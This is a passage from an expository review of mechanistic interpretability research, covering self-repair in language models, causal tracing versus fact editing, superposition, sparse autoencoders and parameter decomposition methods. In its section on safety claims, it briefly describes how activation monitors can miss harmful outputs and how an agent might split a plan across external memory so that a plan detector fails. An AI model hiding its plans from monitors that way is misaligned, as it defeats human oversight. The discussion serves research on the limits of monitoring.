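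Components also work against one another without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers write to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averages about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 unrelated. The correction is also roughly proportional to the previous layer's contribution, so ablating a layer should also remove the next layer's correction. But GPT-2 lacks this pattern and still has backup name movers, so cancellation between neighbouring layers cannot be the whole explanation.

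Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations step by step from their values on one statement in a pair towards their values on the other, and at each step measured the contribution of 81 later units, mostly single neurons.

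The contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly in a straight line as the main signal changed. If a unit switched on only when the main neurons failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted to three settings of the main signal predicted the contributions at two further settings with a typical error of 9 per cent of a unit's range. For 52 of the 68, the contribution to the correct verdict rose as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights, because some of them push against the correct verdict in the intact model. One neuron's contribution in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers reversed the main signal and then exaggerated the reversal.

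This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a straight line does not rule out a backup. In the toy model, B = 4 − A is also a straight line when A is between 0 and 4, yet B is the reason the output survives. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, since the researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They studied one task at one position in the text and ran a smaller test on GPT-2's name circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

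On the true-or-false task, normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a signal with its opposite may not shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

Ahmad and colleagues also show why the measured amount of repair depends on the ablation. They give each replacement value v a "dose":

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

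where a is the neuron's activation on the original statement, a′ is its activation on the paired statement, and m is the average of the two. Leaving the neuron alone gives 1, removing the difference between the statements gives 0, and swapping in the paired activation gives −1. If the activations are 6 and 2, zero ablation gives −2, twice as far beyond the neutral point as a full swap. If they are 5 and 4, it gives −9. Setting a neuron to zero sounds like removing its information, but here it pushes the model towards the wrong verdict much harder than the opposite statement would.

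### How to find a dormant backup

GPT-2's name movers and their backups are still the clearest case of some parts taking over from others. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed the three name movers (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026), the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original activations lowered the preference by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately.

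Their method for finding backups follows the last two columns of the table for the toy model. They measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. The result depends on removing the right heads first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40 per cent, no better than guessing.

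This requires the researcher to know the main parts already, and it is less reliable elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with a direct measurement of repair in 12 cases from four mechanisms. The two agreed more often than not in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The backups may have a use beyond replacing ablated name movers. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups started copying names. On more varied text, some backup heads copy names without any ablation. This fits the idea that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to act leaves a sign in the residual stream that the job is done. If that head were removed, a later one would do the job. Rushing and Nanda consider this speculative and note that previous token and induction heads do not seem to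 have such replacements.

On any of these accounts, "contributes nothing" would be a poor description of a dormant backup. In the toy model, we cannot state B's role without mentioning A.

### One head, two tasks

The definition of a name mover does not limit it to names, so such heads could also play a role in other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name task with a colour task in GPT-2 Medium. A colour prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour.

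The two circuits they found contain 32 heads in total and share 25 of them, or 78 per cent. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads copy a word from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these two groups. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from about 50 to 35 per cent, close to chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

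"Name mover" is therefore too narrow a description. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the prompt and the earlier heads determine whether that is a name or a colour. A researcher who had studied only the first task could correctly report that the model needs these heads to choose a name, but would be wrong to conclude that choosing names is their function. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistors" illustrate the same mistake. Deleting the movers to stop a model from completing names would probably damage its answers about colours too.

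The inhibition heads show that a part can be active without being useful. In the second task, they attend strongly to both correct and incorrect colours, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the correct colour. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. The later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. So the connection between the inhibition and mover heads works in both tasks, although it normally doesn't help the model in the second.

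The 78 per cent figure is less exact than it sounds, because it depends on counting only the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage. Both tasks also end by copying a word from the prompt, which may explain much of the overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of two tasks with yes-or-no answers. Heads that matter in both tasks might weigh the evidence, or they might only produce the answer.

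Some tasks overlap less. Merullo and colleagues mention that GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a phrase with a later year shares essentially no heads with its name circuit. Even for a single task, new wording can require extra connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* concludes from such studies that reuse occurs, but that nobody should assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

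### Does finding a fact tell us where to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the expectation that the best place to change a fact is the part of the network that stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record its activations and the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.923.
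2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token.
4. See how much of the lost probability returns.

To change a fact, they used ROME, which alters one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The inventors of ROME had chosen early-to-middle layers because tracing effects were largest there on average. Hase and colleagues instead compared the two methods fact by fact. They scored each edit by

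(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of it.

Across 652 facts, larger tracing effects at layer 6 went with slightly worse edits (correlation −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

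Part of the reason may be that nearly all the edits worked. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The results are less puzzling given that tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer in a damaged run, while an edit only has to outweigh the old answer. If one layer adds 5 to the score for "Seattle" and an edit to another layer adds 9 to the score for "Rome", the model will output "Rome" even though the first layer still does what it did before.

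Hase and colleagues tried to bring editing and tracing closer together. In one variant of the editing problem, the edit had to restore the true answer from a noisy input, as in tracing. Edit success was then related to the tracing results, but ignoring those results and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

This shows that a successful edit is weak evidence for a claim about location, though it doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where the information is. In many studies, researchers try to confirm such a claim by editing the part they have found and checking that the behaviour changes. To test the claim properly, they would also have to edit other parts and show that those edits work less well.

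### Larger models and further training

Before comparing the two tasks, Merullo and colleagues had to check that GPT-2 Medium has the name circuit. They found every class of head again, but one class had a different role. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the scores of all the names, perhaps as a hedge. In GPT-2 Medium, the one active negative head attends only to the repeated name, so it lowers the score of the wrong answer. It contributes more than any other head to the preference for the right answer.

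So the general procedure changed less with model size than the details did. Other comparisons suggest that broad patterns are fairly stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2024) that found consistent circuits for the name task in Pythia models of different sizes. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their true-or-false experiment on the base versions of their four models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The counterweights reacted in the same way, so instruction training had not created them.

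The interactions between layers can change considerably during pretraining. Patrawala and colleagues looked for cancellation between neighbouring layers at successive stages of OLMo 7B's training. They found no consistent sign of it after 5 per cent of training. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21 per cent, then grew stronger and spread to more layers. An ablation early in training could therefore give a different result from the same ablation on the finished model, even if the ablated layer had not changed, because the next layer had not yet learned to correct its output.

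### What a safety claim has to assume

Some researchers hope to use mechanistic findings to show that an AI system is safe, for instance by finding the parts that produce deceptive answers and removing or monitoring them. This assumes that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for the methods to keep working as the systems become more capable, and that this structure can be used to reliably predict behaviour in untested conditions.

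Self-repair is a problem for the second assumption even when the weights stay the same. If later layers restore 70 per cent of what an ablation removes, removing the part responsible for a behaviour may leave most of it in place. Monitoring has a similar weakness, since experiments have shown that a model can produce harmful outputs while the monitor classifies its activations as harmless.

A model's surroundings also include the software it runs in. Suppose researchers learn to recognise a plan in a model's activations, and a company then puts the model in an agent system with external memory. The model might write its plan to a file and read back one step at a time. The activations in any single run might then represent only one step, and a detector trained on whole plans could miss it.

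The first assumption may fail when the architecture changes. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no explicit attention heads and processes text by updating a state at each token. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that this calculation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to adapt the transformer methods to it. An architecture less like the transformer could require entirely new methods.

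A part can affect a circuit in ways that the wiring diagram doesn't show. In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best designs, to configure a programmable chip to distinguish between two tones. Some cells in the resulting circuit had no connection to the path from input to output, so someone tracing the wiring back from the output would have left them out. Yet the circuit did not work properly without these cells. They seem to have influenced their neighbours through electromagnetic effects.

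Everything that affects a neural network's output is part of its arithmetic, so networks do not have hidden influences of quite this kind. But researchers usually work with a simplified diagram of the network, which can leave out real dependences. Rushing and Nanda note that interpretability work often ignores normalisation or treats it as linear. But normalisation makes each component's effect depend on the size of the whole residual stream, including the output of components not connected to it in the circuit.

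Mechanistic evidence may still be useful for safety despite these examples, since the more radical changes are still hypothetical and the name circuit survived a move to a larger model. But the negative head in GPT-2 Medium shows that a part can keep its place in a circuit while its role changes from hedging the model's answer to helping produce it. A developer who retrains a model or gives it new tools would need to repeat the experiments on the new system before relying on the old result.

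## Are neurons, heads and single weights the right parts to isolate?

Most of the experiments so far isolate or remove neurons, attention heads, MLP blocks or single weights. Engineers build networks from these parts, but training doesn't force each part to do only one job. For example, the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium copy both names and colours. Sharkey and colleagues describe how early researchers studied single neurons, much as neuroscientists had treated the neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. The early researchers found that many neurons respond to several kinds of input, and later work found the same of attention heads. Researchers call such parts polysemantic.

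If a part has several jobs, isolating it doesn't separate those jobs. One remedy is to train networks whose parts each have fewer jobs. For existing networks, researchers have looked in the activations or the weights for new units to isolate instead of neurons and heads.

### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a name". The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons.

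Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to pass on three features. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations h are the sum of the directions of the features present. The next layer reads feature i by computing ReLU(di · h), where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, h is (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative sums into 0, so the next layer reads only feature 1.

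| Feature present | Activations | Readings, intact | Neuron 1 set to 0 | Neuron 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero deletes feature 1 and weakens features 2 and 3 by a quarter. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 impossible to tell apart. Ablating a single neuron can't remove one feature without affecting another, because each neuron helps represent more than one.

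Features in superposition interfere with each other when they occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87) and both readings fall from 1 to 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at a time. Language plausibly meets this condition, since most sentences involve only a few of the many things a model can represent.

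### New units in the activations

Sparse autoencoders can find the directions of the features. An autoencoder turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(E·h + b), ĥ = D·z + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. In the toy layer, a perfect autoencoder would have three features, with directions d1, d2 and d3. A researcher could then remove feature 1 by subtracting z1·d1 from h, which would change nothing on inputs that contain only feature 2 or only feature 3.

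An autoencoder finds the information present at a layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that this does not directly reveal which weights create or use that information. A transcoder comes closer, because it learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a sparse list of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to it at several.

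Researchers can build circuits out of these features, as Anthropic did in its attribution graphs of 2025. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run it on one prompt and record which features are active.
3. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one contributes directly to the later one.
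4. Delete the features that have little influence on the output, and label the rest by looking at other texts that activate them.

The replacement is never exact. If a block adds 10 to the residual stream in some direction and the transcoder adds only 8, an error term supplies the missing 2. With the error terms included, the graph reproduces the real model's output on that prompt. But the error term is an unexplained number recorded from that one run. Anthropic's method also keeps the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular word.

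These gaps can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training computation.

Another objection to transcoders is that they have a different form from the network they replace. A transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP block, so it can carry out computations that the block could not. It may therefore imitate the block's output well but have a different internal structure.

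### New units in the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Its basic unit is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Given an input x, this matrix outputs u multiplied by the number v · x, which measures how much of the direction v is in the input.

Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces. In the toy layer, the matrix that puts three features into two neurons is the sum of three pieces, each of which maps one feature to its direction. Deleting one piece removes its feature and leaves the other two unchanged. All three pieces can contain part of the same weight, whereas learned masks can only keep or delete whole weights.

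The difficulty is that the same matrix has many decompositions. Take the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Here are two ways to write it as a sum of rank-one pieces:

- [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]
- [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

The semicolons separate the rows. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition is better, because only one of its pieces has a nonzero output on each input, while the second decomposition needs both pieces every time. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second is better for the same reason. Researchers therefore can't tell which decomposition is right from the weights alone and also have to consider which inputs the network receives.

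Most parameter decomposition methods look for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) picked the components with the largest estimated influence on the output for each input and required those few to reproduce the network's output. This was computationally demanding because each component could have as many parameters as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) used rank-one components instead and tested them with random ablations.

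Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, builds on this. It repeats these steps many times:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder Δ.
2. For each token, use a second network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece. The importance of Δ is always 0.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength.
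4. Run the altered model and measure how far its output is from the original model's.
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce this distance, with penalties for high importances and for a large Δ.

Some of the multipliers in step 3 are random. Others are adversarial, chosen by gradient ascent to damage the output most. A piece therefore counts as unimportant only if the output stays intact under any combination of multipliers on that piece and all the other unimportant ones.

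VPD's test is stricter than switching everything else off at once. A circuit can pass the usual tests of faithfulness and completeness while leaving out two parts that cancel each other. Under VPD, both parts count as important because removing either one alone changes the output.

A further penalty applies to pieces that are important on many tokens. Without it, a rank-one piece can still perform two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to do one thing when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

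### Decomposing a gradient instead

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start from the effects of changing the weights rather than from the weights themselves. For two random inputs, they calculate how a small change in each weight would move the network's output on the first towards or away from its output on the second. This gives a gradient with one number per weight. They then learn a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to rebuild each pair's gradient.

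They tested this on a larger version of the toy layer, with five features in two neurons. The method found five directions, one for each feature, almost exactly parallel to the ones the network used. Moving the weights along one of these directions changed the output mainly on inputs that contained the matching feature.

The reconstruction was still off by 19 per cent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that occur together. They expect less interference in larger networks, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. A gradient also describes only small changes. Moving far enough along a direction switched off a feature in this network, but they say that switching off a computation is harder when the weights have more complicated effects.

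### What VPD found in a language model

Earlier versions of parameter decomposition had recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including the induction heads of a small transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces across 24 weight matrices. VPD used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 important at each token.

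To see how much of the model these pieces account for, the researchers left out Δ and switched on different sets of pieces. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
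| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Late in training, a model needs a lot of computation for a small improvement, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of training. Running only the pieces that VPD treats as important gives a loss close to the original model's, but only about as good as the original's was after a tenth of its training. The pieces that VPD treats as unimportant must therefore matter collectively, even if each matters very little.

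The most interesting results concern attention. Researchers usually study whole heads, but a computation can be spread across several heads in the same layer. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all the heads together, so a piece can span them. Leaving aside an adjustment for the distance between the words, the score that decides how much a head attends from one token to an earlier one is the sum, over every pair of a query piece and a key piece, of

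(vq · x) × (uq · uk) × (vk · y).

Here x is the input at the current token and y is the input at the earlier one. The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds to x, the middle factor is how well the query and key pieces match in that head, and the last factor is how strongly the key piece responds to y.

Using VPD, researchers found one query piece and one key piece in layer 1, counting from zero, that match in most of the layer's heads. Both are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. When the researchers ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query piece had no visible effect. Someone who studied only whole heads would probably miss this shared piece and call head 1 the previous token head, because about 60 per cent of its attention goes to the previous token. Head 1 also does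 other things, since the rest of its attention goes elsewhere.

Another query piece shows that where a part is active can differ from where it matters. It is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and on verbs like "seem", but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". In "she was", the piece is active but has no effect, because no matching key piece has responded to "she". To describe what it contributes, we have to mention the key pieces it matches, just as we had to mention h1 to describe h2 in the XOR network.

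### One prediction in detail

To trace a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the pieces as they were and fitted new importances for this prediction alone, again using an adversary. This left a circuit of 150 pieces.

They then estimated the strength of each connection by multiplying three numbers: how sensitive the later piece is to the earlier one, how active the earlier one is, and how important it is. They blocked every route through a third piece, so that a connection includes only direct effects. Two routes contribute most to "her":

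- The first starts at "princess". Two pieces in the layer 0 MLP respond to it, and attention in layer 3 carries the result to "lost". It seems to carry the information that the person is female. Removing the last piece on this route from the full model changes the top prediction to "his".
- The second starts at "lost". Pieces in the MLPs of layers 0 and 2 respond to verbs and raise the scores of pronouns that could come next.

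When the researchers fitted the importances without an adversary, only six pieces were left. They lie almost exactly on these two routes, so they look like the mechanism. The table gives the probability of "her" for each circuit.

| Pieces outside the circuit | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| At random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| At strengths chosen by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

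In isolation, the six pieces favour "her" more strongly than the full model does. They still favour "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". They can't suppress the routes to other words, but this makes no difference when those routes are switched off. Circuits that score well above 100 per cent on faithfulness have the same problem.

The result shows that the six pieces are enough only under favourable conditions. It doesn't show that all of the other 144 pieces help to produce "her" in an ordinary run, because the adversary chooses combinations of strengths that would never occur in normal use.

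An ablation shows the same thing. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention pieces in layer 1 from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the isolated circuit, with everything outside it switched off, leaves the probability at about 1. A researcher who tested only the isolated circuit would conclude that these pieces don't matter, even though the full model depends on them.

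Comparing the circuits for two prompts can reveal more than either circuit does alone. The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 pieces, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the 150-piece princess circuit. The version without an adversary again has six pieces. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six pieces from the prince version, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

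Most of the 150 pieces remain unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues also stress that an attribution graph is not an algorithm, since nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The graph records how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them.

### Editing one piece

If a piece does only one thing, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in a layer 2 MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. In one of these pieces, they replaced the write direction u with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

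They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance in the text around emoticons than the manual edit did, but more in text generally. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The researchers call the task cherry-picked because they chose it after noticing that the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

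Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, from the company behind VPD, says the edit shows that the method "identifies real computational machinery". I think the edit's success supports a narrower claim about when the piece responds, because the edit keeps the direction the piece reads and discards the one it wrote. The result gives little evidence about what the piece contributed before the edit.

### When one feature becomes many

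An autoencoder or transcoder often splits one feature into several when its dictionary (the full set of features it has learned) is larger. At the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every example in its training data. It would reproduce each example perfectly with one active feature, but only as a lookup table.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD's rule that unimportant pieces can have any strength protects it against this. To see why, suppose we split the identity matrix badly. Its inputs can point in any direction, but the training data contain only d1, d2 and d3 from the toy layer. We make one piece, di·diᵀ, for each of these inputs, and when an input appears, we call only its own piece important. We then add a remainder so that everything sums to the identity matrix.

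On input d1, the first piece returns the correct answer, d1, when the other pieces are off. But the second piece also responds to this input, because d2 · d1 is −0.5, and if we leave it on, it adds (0.25, −0.43) and the output points the wrong way. If we leave all three pieces on, the output is 1.5 times as large as it should be. VPD would reject these pieces, but a method that tests them only with the unused ones switched off would accept them.

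When the researchers allowed VPD between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features, whether they had room for 4,000 or 32,000. The researchers also report that VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objectives.

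VPD still depends on the experimenter's settings, and the most important may be the strength of the adversary. With 20 steps of search, the KL divergence between the altered model's output and the original's was 0.83. With 160 steps, it was 25.3. So some ways of ablating the supposedly unimportant pieces wreck the output.

A perfect defence against adversarial ablations may not be desirable either. Suppose 50 unused pieces each add 0.1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, so that they cancel. An adversary could raise the output by 5 by switching off the 50 that subtract, although each piece changes it by only 0.1. To resist this, VPD would have to classify all 100 as important. Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled way to decide how much robustness to require, and suggest testing the ablations that researchers would realistically want to perform.

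### Do the units only look meaningful?

Researchers usually check whether a unit is interpretable by looking at the texts that activate it. In an intruder test, a language model has to find the one text that doesn't belong among several that activate the unit. VPD pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features on this test when importances below 0.1 were ignored.

But a high score doesn't require the network to have learned anything. A network with random weights still gives every occurrence of "bank" the same starting list of numbers. A dictionary trained on its activations could easily contain a unit that responds to "bank", and that unit would pass. The test shows that a unit's inputs have something in common, but not that the network uses it. As with masks, a sensible control is to run the same method on an untrained network.

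Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on larger models. ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of weight pieces together, so that each feature switches one piece on or off. The active pieces must reproduce the output of their own weight matrix rather than that of the whole model. Cao and colleagues also included a transcoder in the comparison, which they show is a special case of the same scheme.

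The tests used one weight matrix from each of three models. The intruder test had five texts, so guessing would score 0.20. The editing test removed the pieces that seemed to most affect a chosen feature from a separate autoencoder, then measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. A score of 1 means that removing these pieces worked no better than removing random ones.

| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
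|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Editing, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

This is a poor result for VPD, though it comes from the inventors of a rival method. VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models even when they ignored low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done. One likely reason is that VPD learns from the model's final output, which is far from a matrix in the middle of a deep network. The editing test may also favour ASPD and transcoders, because it measures success by autoencoder features and both methods build their pieces around such features.

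ASPD drops the requirement that unimportant pieces can have any strength, because adding it had mixed or negative effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. It therefore lacks VPD's protection against splitting.

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small to look for the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John". They found pieces inside the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. One output piece in duplicate token head 3.0 and another in induction head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to S-inhibition head 8.6. Removing one query piece and one key piece from head 8.6 largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name.

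It is reassuring that analyses of such different units led to the same account, but some of the pieces were less specific than the account requires. For example, head 5.5 had a piece for "the word after a name", while the task needs "the word after John".

### Choosing units by compression

With so many possible units, researchers need some way to choose between them. Compression is an obvious candidate, since a good explanation is shorter than what it explains. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose to choose, among the decompositions that are faithful enough, the one with the shortest total description. They divide its length into

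L = L(wiring) + L(components) + L(interpretation).

The first two terms measure how much it takes to specify how the parts connect and what each one computes. The third measures how much it takes to relate those parts to concepts a person understands.

Splitting a block into pieces helps only if it saves more bits in describing the block than it adds in explaining the pieces. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. Suppose a block takes 1,000 bits to describe, and we split it into ten pieces of 60 bits each, with 150 bits for the connections. The total is now 750 bits, a saving of 250. If the pieces are so strange that explaining them takes 300 bits more than explaining the block did, the split has made the explanation worse. The criterion also counts against very fine decompositions, because the connections eventually take more bits to describe than the simpler pieces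 save.

Their standard of faithfulness applies to the parts as well as the whole. An explanation must contain enough detail to reconstruct what each component does, within a tolerance the user chooses. Calling every component "a mathematical function" would be true and very short, but too vague to meet this standard.

Compression could help with feature splitting, but only if we count the bits needed to describe the dictionary as well as the active features. Picking one feature out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and picking one out of 32,768 takes 15. If a typical input needs 50 active features from the smaller dictionary and 36 from the larger one, the descriptions take 600 and 540 bits. The larger dictionary gives the shorter description, even if all it has done is split features. It loses this advantage if we also count the dictionary itself, which is eight times as long.

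Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related problem with their own method, VPD. It looks for a short description of the weights in use on each input, but we want a short description of the computation, and a simple set of weights could still interact in complicated ways. They say nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece is.

The interpretation term is harder still, because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easy to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code ranks decompositions in the same order of difficulty as people do, then any compression that preserves the model's behaviour also improves the explanation. But the proof assumes that the rankings match, which researchers would have to establish through experiments with people. Until then, the choice of code partly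 determines which units are selected, as the choice of dictionary size did before. The code is at least explicit, so researchers who prefer different units can check whether they still disagree under a different code.

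## Can a network be trained so that its parts can be isolated?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to look for separable units in a network that has already been trained. They can also change the training so that the network develops separable parts. Some limit the number of connections, hoping for circuits that a person can read. Others decide in advance which weights will learn from which data, so that a developer can later remove an ability by deleting its weights.

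### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron has a connection to every channel of the residual stream, meaning every number in a token's list. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI without most of these connections. Each training step works like this:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
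2. In each weight matrix, keep only the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
3. During the first half of training, keep slightly fewer weights than in the previous step, until the number reaches its target.

A deleted weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so a network with few connections should spread its concepts less.

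The models learned to predict Python code. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations, and learned a mask for each task. The mask selects small parts, such as one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a block reads from a residual channel. They mean-ablated everything else and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

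These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of the difference probably comes from measuring size by the number of connections. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 connections between them, while a sparse model might have 20.

Ablating only a task's circuit in the full model severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits pass the usual tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

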